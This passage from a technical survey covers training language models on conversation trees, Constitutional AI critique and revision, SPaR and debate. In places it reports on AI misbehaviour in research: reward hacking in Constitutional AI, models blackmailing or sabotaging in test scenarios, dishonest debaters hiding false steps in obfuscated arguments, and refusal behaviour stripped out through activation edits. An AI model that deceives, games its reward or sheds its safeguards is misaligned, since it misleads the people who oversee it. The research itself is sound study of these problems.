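Nearly all of DACT's lead in mean score over GPT-5.5 with the rubric comes from one client, the round-eight version of DACT's own client. With that client, DACT scored 4.25 and GPT-5.5 scored 3.33. Across the other three clients, which GPT-5.4-mini played, DACT averaged about 4.24 and GPT-5.5 about 4.21. The difference in errors is more robust. With the resistant client, for example, DACT's error rate was 0.66 percent, compared with 25.51 percent for GPT-5.5. But, as in Preference Tree Optimization, the same judge supplied both the training signal and the test scores.

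In an ablation, a test that removes part of a system, Long and colleagues froze the client and trained only the coach. After twelve rounds the coach scored 3.10, against 4.25 for the full system. They argue that the coach soon learned to handle everything the frozen client did, so siblings scored too much alike to form useful pairs. This is plausible, but the test again used the round-eight client, which only the full system had trained with. That client was also rather specialised. With the untrained coach, it was emotional in 82.5 percent of turns, compared with 13.5 percent for the original client, probably because the rubric makes it hard for a coach to score well with a distressed client.

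Long and colleagues also had a practitioner trained in motivational interviewing rank 80 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 pairs (77.5 percent). Agreement was 90 percent for pairs from round three, 65 percent for round nine and 75 percent for round twelve. They suggest that siblings became harder to tell apart as the coach improved, though with 20 pairs per round some of the decline may be chance. The 80 pairs had the widest score gaps in their rounds, but training used all the pairs, so agreement across the whole training set may well be lower. With only one rater, the study also didn't measure how often two practitioners would agree.

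### Choosing which siblings to pair

Other systems are more selective about which score differences become preference pairs. Suppose four sibling replies have scores of 9, 7, 6 and 2. The table shows the pairs that different rules would keep, with the higher-scoring reply first.

| Rule | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| Any difference | 9–7, 9–6, 9–2, 7–6, 7–2, 6–2 |
| Best against worst | 9–2 |
| One score above 5 and the other below | 9–2, 7–2, 6–2 |
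| Better score above 5 and a gap of at least 2 | 9–7, 9–6, 9–2, 7–2, 6–2 |

Preference Tree Optimization pairs the best reply with the worst, which gives a clear contrast but leaves the replies in between unused. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold. Each branch combines a support strategy with a reply that carries it out, and Monte Carlo tree search explores the branches. A preferred reply must belong to a complete conversation in which every supporter turn scores above the threshold. Sibling replies that score below the threshold become the rejected replies. This method expanded 100 conversations into 423.

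Zhao and colleagues measured how well a model's choice of strategy matched the reference conversations, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives every strategy equal weight. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.79 at the start and 31.25 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good examples. Training on the preference pairs raised the score to 34.51. When they replaced the low-scoring siblings with replies that used a randomly chosen strategy, the score was 31.79, so most of the benefit for that model came from contrasting good replies with ones the search had found to be bad. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern, but for Qwen2.5-7B the random replies worked almost as well.

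The pairs were imperfect. In a human check of 100 pairs, evaluators favoured the preferred reply's strategy in 61 percent of comparisons and the rejected reply's in 15 percent. On empathy, they favoured the preferred reply in only 46 percent and the rejected reply in 33 percent. Preferred replies were also 27 percent longer, and DPO would reinforce that difference.

*Optima* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an older system, applies the gap rule. It trains one model to play two agents that each hold part of the information needed to answer a question. The reward for a finished conversation combines the correctness of the answer, a penalty for length and a bonus for wording that is probable under the original model, which keeps the messages readable. Each earlier node's reward is the average of its children's rewards. Two replies form a pair if they share a history, the better one clears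 a minimum score and the gap between their scores is large enough. Optima then keeps the half of the pairs whose better reply scored highest. In the example above, this favours 9–7, a small difference between two good replies, over 6–2, a more obvious difference.

On a set of questions that require combining two facts, untrained agents scored 25.9 out of 100 and used 544 tokens. Imitating the best conversations raised the score to 72.4 with 61 tokens, and alternating imitation with training on preference pairs raised it to 74.2 with 55. Training on pairs alone used the fewest tokens, 36, but raised the score only to 66.1.

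A pair can also consist of two whole conversations. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) compared whole-conversation pairs with single-turn pairs on word games such as Taboo and Wordle, in which a program decides who succeeds. For whole-conversation pairs, they matched a successful game with a failed one from the same starting point, which gave 10,123 pairs. For single-turn pairs, they matched each turn of a successful game with a different turn that followed the same history, which gave 87,626. The score in the table combines how often a model kept to the rules with how well it played. "New" games are types that did not appear in training.

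| Training of Llama-3.1 | 8B, trained games | 8B, new games | 70B, trained games | 70B, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.39 | 24.58 | 37.24 | 47.37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.11 | 22.53 | 53.60 | 54.40 |
| The same, then whole-dialogue pairs | 32.33 | 19.50 | 36.92 | 45.46 |
| The same, then single-turn pairs | 33.29 | 20.96 | 38.68 | 50.65 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 24.89 | 33.92 | not run | not run |

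Single-turn pairs did slightly better in every column, but there were more than eight times as many of them. Both kinds left the model worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. Part of the problem is credit assignment. Horst and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed every turn in a successful game was good, although players often win after a bad guess. The games also came from many different models, so the pairs may have consisted mostly of replies that Llama would seldom produce. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model itself play eight games from the same start and rewards each according to how it compares with the group. Only this kind of training improved the 8B model's performance on new games.

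### Learning from complete conversations

A comparison of siblings can't reveal that the prefix was already a mistake. If a counsellor has lost the client's trust by the fifth turn, every branch from there may be poor, and the pair teaches only which reply is less bad. Lang and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with multi-turn preference optimization, which compares complete conversations from the same starting point, even if they diverge at the first turn. Its objective is

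$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

where $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers a conversation by policy $\pi$ to one by policy $\pi'$. The solution is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, known in game theory as a Nash equilibrium. It doesn't require replies to have a fixed quality, as the Bradley-Terry model does, so it still makes sense if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

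The policy trains by competing with itself. In each round it produces two conversations, and a preference model estimates which one the judge would favour. A second network learns to predict this result from each turn, and training favours replies that improve the predicted result. Credit assignment therefore depends on that network's accuracy.

Lang and colleagues tested the method on a model that teaches a simulated student. Gemini Ultra preferred the best version to a model trained on single-turn ratings in 72 percent of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 95 percent at 3 billion. Here too, Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training preferences.

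One of Lang and colleagues' baselines continued the conversation after two sibling replies and compared the endings, much as a tree method does. A smaller judge preferred the resulting model to the one trained on immediate ratings only 48.5 percent of the time, so looking ahead didn't help. They suspect that the comparisons went out of date as the policy changed. DACT and Preference Tree Optimization grow new trees every round, which should reduce this problem.

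Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, also dates from 2024 and collects new data every round. It lets the current policy hold a conversation, picks a turn at random, samples a second reply there and runs that branch to the end as well. It then minimises

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,[\,g(y_1) - g(y_2)\,] - [\,R_1 - R_2\,]\Big)^2$$

where $g$ is the log ratio from the DPO loss, with the previous round's policy as the reference, and $\eta$ sets how far the policy may move in one round. DPO uses only the fact that one reply won. REFUEL also uses the margin, so a reward gap twice as large calls for twice as large a shift between the two log ratios.

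Llama-3-8B trained this way held five-turn conversations with a simulated user, and GPT-4 preferred its replies to those of the untrained model 56.64 percent of the time. By the fifth turn, the trained model led Llama-3.1-70B by 58.6 to 55.4 percent, although the larger model had the better average over all five turns.

Two partial versions help explain the gain. One trained on every turn but took its prefixes from an existing dataset, and averaged 54.18 percent. The other trained only on the last turn but used the model's own prefixes, and averaged 54.24 percent. Using the model's own prefixes reduces covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in training and in use. With 500 test conversations, each figure is uncertain by a point or two, so the evidence that combining the two features helps is suggestive at best.

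*CollabLLM*, whose look-ahead reward came up earlier, offers better evidence on what people think of the result. It scores each simulated conversation as

$$R = S - \min(\lambda T, 1) + J$$

where $S$ measures how well the final document, code or answer matches a reference. $T$ is the number of tokens, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length and $J$ is a judge's rating of the interaction from 0 to 1. The average of $R$ over the rollouts from a reply can either rank siblings for DPO or serve directly as a reward.

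On average, this training improved task performance by 18.5 percent and interactivity by 46.3 percent over the best baselines. These gains are relative. Accuracy on mathematics problems, for example, rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent. The baselines used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, without this training, so the averages don't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead. A separate ablation on document writing tested this, and look-ahead rewards beat immediate ones, including an immediate version of the same formula. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4 percent less time.

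*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tree but trains the policy on paths through it. It assigns each point in a conversation a "flow", which is the point's value from the tree search multiplied by a learned correction. The flow at a later point should equal the flow at an earlier one multiplied by the probabilities of the strategies chosen in between. If a point with a flow of 0.8 leads to two others with flows of 0.6 and 0.2, the policy should choose the first strategy 75 percent of the time. The loss penalises departures from this rule over every stretch of a conversation (55 stretches in a ten-turn conversation), so a good outcome late on directly affects how the policy learns to make early choices. The resulting model scored 62.84 for choice of strategy on one dataset, compared with 58.91 for Claude 3.5. Its accuracy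 still depends on the search values, which come from a simulated user and a model judge.

### Whether multi-turn data beats single-turn data

In *TurnWise*, the most direct recent test of multi-turn training data, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same request twice, once on its own and once at the end of a longer conversation, and had GPT-4.1 choose the better answer. GPT-5 Chat's answer in the longer conversation won 40.2 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if earlier turns did no harm.

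Graf and colleagues then added multi-turn conversations to the training data of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose preference data had been single-turn. Adding 20,000 of these conversations to the DPO stage raised the model's share of wins from 35.0 to 44.2 percent. Against a fixed set of GPT-4 answers, its win rate rose by 6.0 points in longer conversations and 1.9 points on single requests. The larger gain in longer conversations suggests that the multi-turn format mattered, though some of the improvement may have come from simply having more data. Scores for following instructions and general knowledge hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 multi-turn conversations raised the share of wins from 30.1 to 42.9 percent, but lowered both scores by about five points.

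This is good evidence for including some multi-turn data, and weaker evidence for using conversation trees. Most of the conversations had no branches or simulated reactions. GPT-4.1 wrote several related user messages independently, and the researchers placed them before an existing request. Each preference pair compared a stronger model's reply with a weaker one's, so there was no need to propagate scores back from later turns. The final request also made sense on its own, so the test measures whether a model stays competent late in a conversation, not whether it can steer one towards a good outcome.

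Graf and colleagues also tried self-talk, in which a model plays the user and reacts to each reply. In supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 conversations with stacked messages gave 42.9 percent, while a mixture of these and self-talk gave 41.9 percent. In the DPO stage, the figures were 41.2 and 40.9 percent, respectively. For this skill, self-talk had no measurable advantage over stacking messages, which takes less compute.

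## Critique and revision under written principles

A judge that ranks sibling replies can only choose among the replies the model produced. If the model answers every hostile question with hostility, the best of four replies may still be a bad example to learn from. In a critique chain, the model instead revises its first attempt into a better reply.

### How Constitutional AI works

Bai and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which readily assisted with harmful requests, and collected 182,831 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest.

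In the first phase, the model answered each prompt and then criticised and revised its answer four times. Each round used one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Each principle consisted of an instruction to identify faults in the last reply, such as harmful or illegal content, and an instruction to rewrite the reply without them. Supervised fine-tuning then taught a pretrained model to produce the revised answers directly. The training data also included ordinary helpful replies to keep the model useful.

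In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a separate feedback model compared them under a principle from a second set of 16. A preference model, also called a reward model, was then trained on these comparisons, one per prompt, and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

An invented example shows both phases.

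| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | A user found their sister's first short story dull and asks what to tell her. |
| First answer | Tell her that you loved every page. |
| Principle | Advice should be honest without being unkind. |
| Critique | The answer recommends a lie, and she might send the story to a magazine because of it. |
| Revision | Tell her which scene you liked best, then mention where the story lost you. |
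| Later reply A | Praise the dialogue and say that the middle felt slow. |
| Later reply B | Say that you don't read much fiction. |
| Label | 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B |

The first phase trains on the question and the revision. The second phase uses a label computed from the feedback model's next-token probabilities. If the model gives 0.60 to "A", 0.20 to "B", and the rest to other tokens, dividing the first two by their sum, 0.80, gives a soft label of 0.75 and 0.25. A hard label would record 1 and 0.

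The difference affects how far apart training pushes the two rewards. If $p$ is the label for A, the loss under the Bradley-Terry model is

$$L = -\,p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

and it is smallest when

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a soft label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the preference model's scores for the two replies differ by 1.10. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, without ever reaching a minimum. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels. They suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options it gave 75 percent were right about 75 percent of the time.

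They also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, which made larger models more accurate on 438 test comparisons. But the reasoning usually ended by naming an option, so the model then gave that option a probability near 1 even when the case was close. A label of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6, and assistants trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which reduces the gap to at most 0.41, helped more. This clamping discards information, since an obvious case and a close one can both end up at 0.6, but the reasoning had already made most of the probabilities uninformative.

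Crowdworkers tested the models by talking to two at once and choosing the better reply at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. At a given level of helpfulness, the 52-billion-parameter model trained in both phases was less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it was hardly ever evasive. The second phase was essential, because with the first phase alone the model was both more harmful and less helpful than the one trained on human labels.

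The comparison is somewhat biased towards Constitutional AI. The people who gave the older labels had preferred evasive replies, whereas crowdworkers in the test were instructed to prefer replies that explained their objections. Human labels collected under the new instructions would have made the comparison fairer.

Too much reinforcement learning also caused reward hacking. The model became overly harsh or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

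### Whether the critique matters

Bai and colleagues tested skipping the critique and asking for a revision straight away. They scored the revisions for harmfulness using a preference model trained on human judgements. Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one published chain, a user asks how to shoplift. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the next critique describes this response as perfect. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the conversation had not mentioned children. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed little. Average harmlessness scores still rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell.

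Bai and colleagues kept the critique partly because it may make the model's reasoning more transparent. That benefit is doubtful if a revision can improve on the answer even when the critique is wrong, because the critique a developer reads may not explain why the revision is better.

### From a chain to a tree

A critique chain is a conversation tree with one branch per step. Widening it means sampling several revisions of the same answer and then several revisions of each of those.

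```
ANSWER: breaks the instruction
|
+-- REVISION 1: still breaks it
|   +-- REVISION 1a: still breaks it
|   +-- REVISION 1b: follows it   --> pair with ANSWER
|
+-- REVISION 2: still breaks it
    +-- REVISION 2a: still breaks it
    +-- REVISION 2b: still breaks it
```

A chain that followed revisions 1 and 1a would fail. If each revision had an independent 30 percent chance of success, a chain of two would succeed 51 percent of the time and this tree of six 88 percent. Real revisions by the same model tend to repeat the same faults, so the gain would be smaller. The tree also needs a judge to recognise success, whereas Constitutional AI ran four rounds and trained on the results without filtering them.

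*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses such a tree to teach models to follow instructions with several requirements. It revises answers instead of sampling new ones mainly because the answers in ordinary preference pairs also differ in ways unrelated to the instruction. Suppose the instruction is to write a story that ends with the sentence "The devil is in the details". One reply retells *Little Red Riding Hood* and ends correctly, while another retells *Hansel and Gretel* and leaves out the required ending. The pair is supposed to teach the model about the ending, but nearly every other word differs as well.

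DPO has no way of telling which differences matter. The log ratio $g(y)$ in its loss is a sum over the tokens of the reply:

$$g(y) = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss depends on $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$. Terms cancel up to the first token at which the two replies differ, because the tokens and everything before them are identical. If the same story appears with two different endings, only the endings remain. If the stories differ from the first sentence, nothing cancels, and training makes the whole of *Little Red Riding Hood* more probable. More pairs won't help if a distraction, such as greater length, regularly accompanies the better reply.

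Cheng and colleagues demonstrated this with two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, in uppercase or lowercase. The losing replies were in lowercase. When the winning replies were in uppercase, the model quickly learned to use capitals but learned the task less well than when the winning replies were also in lowercase. In the second task, the model had to write a story with a given first and last sentence. Training on pairs of different stories made the model worse at this, while training on pairs that kept the same story improved it.

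SPaR starts two copies of a model in different roles. The actor follows instructions, and the refiner judges and revises the actor's replies. Each round has four steps.

1. The actor samples several replies to each of 10,000 prompts.
2. The refiner judges each reply several times, and a majority vote decides whether it follows the instruction.
3. For each failure, the refiner writes revisions and judges them, expanding the tree until it accepts one.
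4. DPO trains the actor on pairs of the original failure and the accepted revision. Supervised fine-tuning trains the refiner on its successful revisions and on the judgements that agreed with the majority.

Before the first round, the smaller models also learned from a stronger one, GPT-4o-mini, which supplied example replies, judgements and revisions. The table shows scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. IFEval has 541 instructions that a program can check, such as to write a certain number of words. FollowBench covers more subjective requirements and relies partly on a model to judge replies. Self-Rewarding is an earlier method in which a model scores its own independently sampled replies.

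| Training | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 63.5 |
| Imitating the stronger model | 78.0 | 66.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | 79.3 | 67.0 |
| SPaR, three rounds | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| SPaR, with tree search when answering | 83.7 | 69.4 |

Imitating the stronger model accounted for more than half of SPaR's gain on FollowBench but almost none of its gain on IFEval. The IFEval result is particularly useful because a program computes the score, so the gain can't have come from matching a judge's preferences. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which skipped the imitation stage, rose from 83.4 to 86.1 on IFEval and from 70.8 to 74.3 on FollowBench.

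In Cheng and colleagues' ablations, the 8B model with the full system met every requirement on 78.0 percent of IFEval prompts. Removing the refined pairs lowered this by 2.6 points, removing tree search by 2.0, and removing the repeated rounds by 0.9. FollowBench scores fell by 3.1, 1.7 and 2.0 points respectively. With 541 prompts, the sampling error is nearly two points, so the ranking of the three parts is uncertain, but every removal lowered both scores. The refined pairs were only somewhat more alike than ordinary ones, with a text similarity of 0.90 against 0.85, so most irrelevant differences in ordinary pairs are probably smaller than a change of fairy tale.

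The refiner is the weaker part of the system. Its revisions improved only a little over the three rounds when GPT-4o judged them, but much more when the final refiner did. On 200 test cases, GPT-4o accepted 73.5 percent of the revisions made before the three rounds and 79.0 percent of those made after. The final refiner accepted 71.0 percent of the same early revisions and 90.5 percent of its own.

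Tree search makes such errors more harmful on hard prompts. Suppose a refiner accepts 90 percent of good revisions and 15 percent of bad ones. If 30 percent of revisions are good, 72 percent of those it accepts are good. If only 5 percent are good, the figure falls to 24 percent. A search that continues until the refiner accepts something will therefore label many failures as successes on the hardest prompts. Label leakage is also possible, because the winner in every pair is a revision and any phrase typical of revisions can reveal the label.

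### Replications on small open models

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse*, repeated both phases of Constitutional AI with Llama-3-8B, using DPO for the second phase and GPT-4o to choose between replies. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 percent. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of this loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, while the first-turn score fell from 6.84 to 6.63. One possible reason is that the training examples paired a question with a single revised reply.

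The model also showed signs of collapse. Some replies ended by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to first-phase revisions that contained strings of repeated emojis, which the model had learned to imitate as repeated sentences. Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. But the study tested one model size and didn't repeat the training with the emojis removed, so it better supports the more modest lesson that developers need to clean the revisions before training on them.

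Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs*, tested critique and revision without training on the results. They took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and removed their tendency to refuse harmful requests by suppressing one direction in their activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its replies and revised them. The two models based on Llama greatly reduced the harm in their replies, especially the one trained to reason at length. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some of their critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

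Both models could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice tests. Qwen-2.5 scored from 67.5 to 88 percent across the seven categories of one test, but when asked directly whether an action was wrong, it almost always answered no. It could identify harm but didn't apply that ability in its critiques. Suppressing refusals may be responsible, since it lowered Qwen-2.5's score on a test of everyday morality by 20 points. Unaltered models might therefore do better.

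The practice has spread in various forms. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, aligned it with principles based on Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses critique and revision to fine-tune a Mistral model and tells the reviser to use only the specific critique. This makes the critique a more faithful record of what changed and prevents good revisions from following bad critiques, as they often did in the original experiments.

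### Claude's 2026 constitution as training data

Anthropic now uses a long document instead of the short list of principles. It announced in January 2026 that Claude uses this new constitution to generate several kinds of training data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, replies in line with its values, and rankings of possible replies. The replies and rankings correspond to the two phases of the 2022 method. Anthropic didn't specify in the announcement how much data of each kind goes into training.

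*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mostly explains its reasoning and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases. It argues that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. A model that learns to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

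*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides evidence on how well such data works. The paper tests models in fictional scenarios where they could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 percent. Choosing the examples by their preference model scores worked even less well.

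A much smaller dataset, in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas, did better. Claude drafts the user's message and improves it, then replies under an instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it reviews the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the reply. Training on this data reduced misbehaviour to about 1 percent. Without the final review and rewrite, the figure was 19 percent, hardly better than no training. Without the improvement to the user's message, it was 2 percent.

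Bai and colleagues found that removing the critique but keeping the revision made little difference in large models, whereas Kutasov and colleagues removed both the review and the rewrite. Both results are consistent with most of the benefit coming from the revision. Claude Sonnet 4 both rewrote the replies and learned from them, so a model can improve on its own first attempt when it is given the standard. The tests cover only three kinds of scenario, though the trained model also did better on a broader automated assessment.

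### Whether a model can find its own mistakes

A model can't criticise an error it can't recognise, but some errors go uncorrected only because the model doesn't check for them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in a message from someone else. Models often corrected the error in someone else's message but continued past it in their own, which the study calls the self-correction blind spot. The blind spot was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Across fourteen open models it averaged 64.5 percent, and adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3 percent, as *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports. One word can't supply missing knowledge, so the models must have been able to recognise most of these errors already.

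A critique request has the same effect as "Wait", but a stronger one, which helps explain why critique chains work. But asking a model to list what is harmful in a reply implies that something is, which may be why so many of the early critiques were overstated. Chacón Menke and Phan found that their models flagged fewer harmless replies when the instruction recommended refusing only "if necessary".

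Criticism can also spoil a correct answer. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models answer multiple-choice science questions, then gave them feedback that challenged the answer, asked for a check or expressed approval. The feedback contained no information about the solution. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 2.78 percent of its answers and spoiled 2.68 percent. Rewarding the final answer raised both figures, to 3.89 and 3.72 percent, so the net gain was still close to zero. Xu and colleagues then rewarded the change from the first answer to the second.

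| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The full system corrected 13.54 percent of answers and made 4.58 percent wrong that had been right, a net gain of about nine percentage points. Part of this gain came from an additional model that decided the final answer after the exchange. First answers hardly improved, so the model had mainly become better at revising them. This is good evidence that models can learn when to revise their answers, at least where ground truth is available to compute the reward.

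Revisions under a principle such as kindness can't be checked against a correct answer, so another judge has to decide whether a revision was a correction, and that judge may make the same mistakes as the model. Training the critic helps, but much of the improvement can come from imitating a stronger model. The SPaR refiner's accuracy in judging whether replies followed instructions rose from 53.8 to 65.5 percent through such imitation, and then to 68.3 percent over three rounds of self-play.

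Writing down a new principle doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it either. *Reflect* (2026) tested Self-Refine, a method in which a model gives itself feedback. The feedback was sometimes based on helpfulness or harmlessness instead of the constitution the researchers had supplied, probably because earlier training had instilled those values. The researchers had to rewrite the prompts and their worked examples to refer to the constitution. A developer who trained on the original feedback would have reinforced the old values while intending to teach the new ones.

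## Debate as a tree of claims

A critique chain relies on a model to find its own mistakes. In debate, a second copy of the model looks for them and is rewarded for finding them. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, both copies see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate only serves to produce the training reward, so the trained model can answer questions without debating.

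"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice switched to Hawaii at this point, she should lose, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument.

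Irving and colleagues also ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. However, the agents could reveal only genuine pixels, while agents in a verbal debate can make false statements.

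### One path through the tree

Arguments form a tree because claims depend on other claims. Suppose every claim depends on five subclaims, and after four levels of splitting, the subclaims are simple enough for a judge to check. The tree then has $5^4 = 625$ of these checkable claims as its leaves. In a recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into five, Bob picks one to contest, Alice splits that one, and so on. After four rounds, Alice has stated 20 subclaims. The judge then checks one leaf, and Bob wins if it is false.

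That leaf is good evidence about the other 624 leaves only if Bob chooses well. If Alice's answer depends on a single false leaf, Bob will always reach it if he recognises the faulty subclaim at every level, but only once in 625 debates on average if he picks at random.

Optimal play means each debater makes the best choice available, given that the opponent will do the same. In a small tree, one can find it by working backwards. The invented numbers below are the chances that the judge sides with Alice.

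```
ALICE, OPTION 1: pay off the loan now
|-- BOB: you would have less cash in hand      0.9
|-- BOB: the early-repayment fee is high       0.3

ALICE, OPTION 2: keep to the monthly payments
|-- BOB: you would be in debt for longer       0.6
|-- BOB: you would pay more interest           0.5
```

Bob wants the lowest number, so he would answer option 1 with the fee (0.3) and option 2 with the interest (0.5). Alice should therefore choose option 2. Averaging over Bob's replies would favour option 1, by 0.6 to 0.55. DACT and CollabLLM average replies this way because a simulated user, unlike a debater, isn't trying to expose the assistant's mistakes.

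### What perfect debaters could achieve

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. Their judge is an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a model supplies solutions for it to check, it can handle the class NP. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win on question $q$ if

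$$\exists x\, \forall y : H(q,x,y) = 1$$

In words, there is a statement $x$ for Alice such that the judge sides with her for every reply $y$ Bob gives. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

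For example, suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also state how many are below 50 and how many are above. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob picks it. Alice then splits that range in half and gives a count for each half, and they repeat this until a single number remains, which takes at most seven halvings. The judge tests whether that number is prime. About 665 halvings would be enough for all numbers of up to 200 digits, which are too many for any computer to test one by one.

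The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the example, Bob has to know the true count in every range, which is the problem the judge couldn't solve. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical learning algorithms to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result also assumes that the judge is always right about the final claim, but Elasky and colleagues found that some model judges summarised a critic's objection instead of checking it.

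*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also assumes all-powerful debaters and calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. For essentially the same class of problems, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have performed, Bob gives the position of a faulty step, and the judge checks that step. If the calculation is a circuit with a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find the gate and three more to check it.

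### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when debaters have limited computing power. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false.

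Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors apart from 1 and itself, and splits this into the subclaims that there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one subclaim is false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which one to contest in each round could factor the number. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can insist that the honest side's proof contains an error somewhere.

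In the tree with 625 leaves, a dishonest Alice with one false leaf would win 624 out of 625 debates against an opponent who has to guess, while an honest Alice would win all 625. Training would therefore give her almost no incentive to be honest.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can build an argument for a wrong answer without knowing which step is false. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent subclaims of this kind are all true is about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly contains a falsehood.

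Barnes and Christiano regard the RSA example as a simplification, because a judge might notice how different the two arguments look. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 claims each, even with less than half of each tree written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a leaf. Experts may also know an answer from experience but be unable to break their reasoning into steps that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument is trustworthy only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

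One response is to give up the tree. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates with no imposed structure, which can end undecided if neither side makes a clear case.

### Writing out the whole argument

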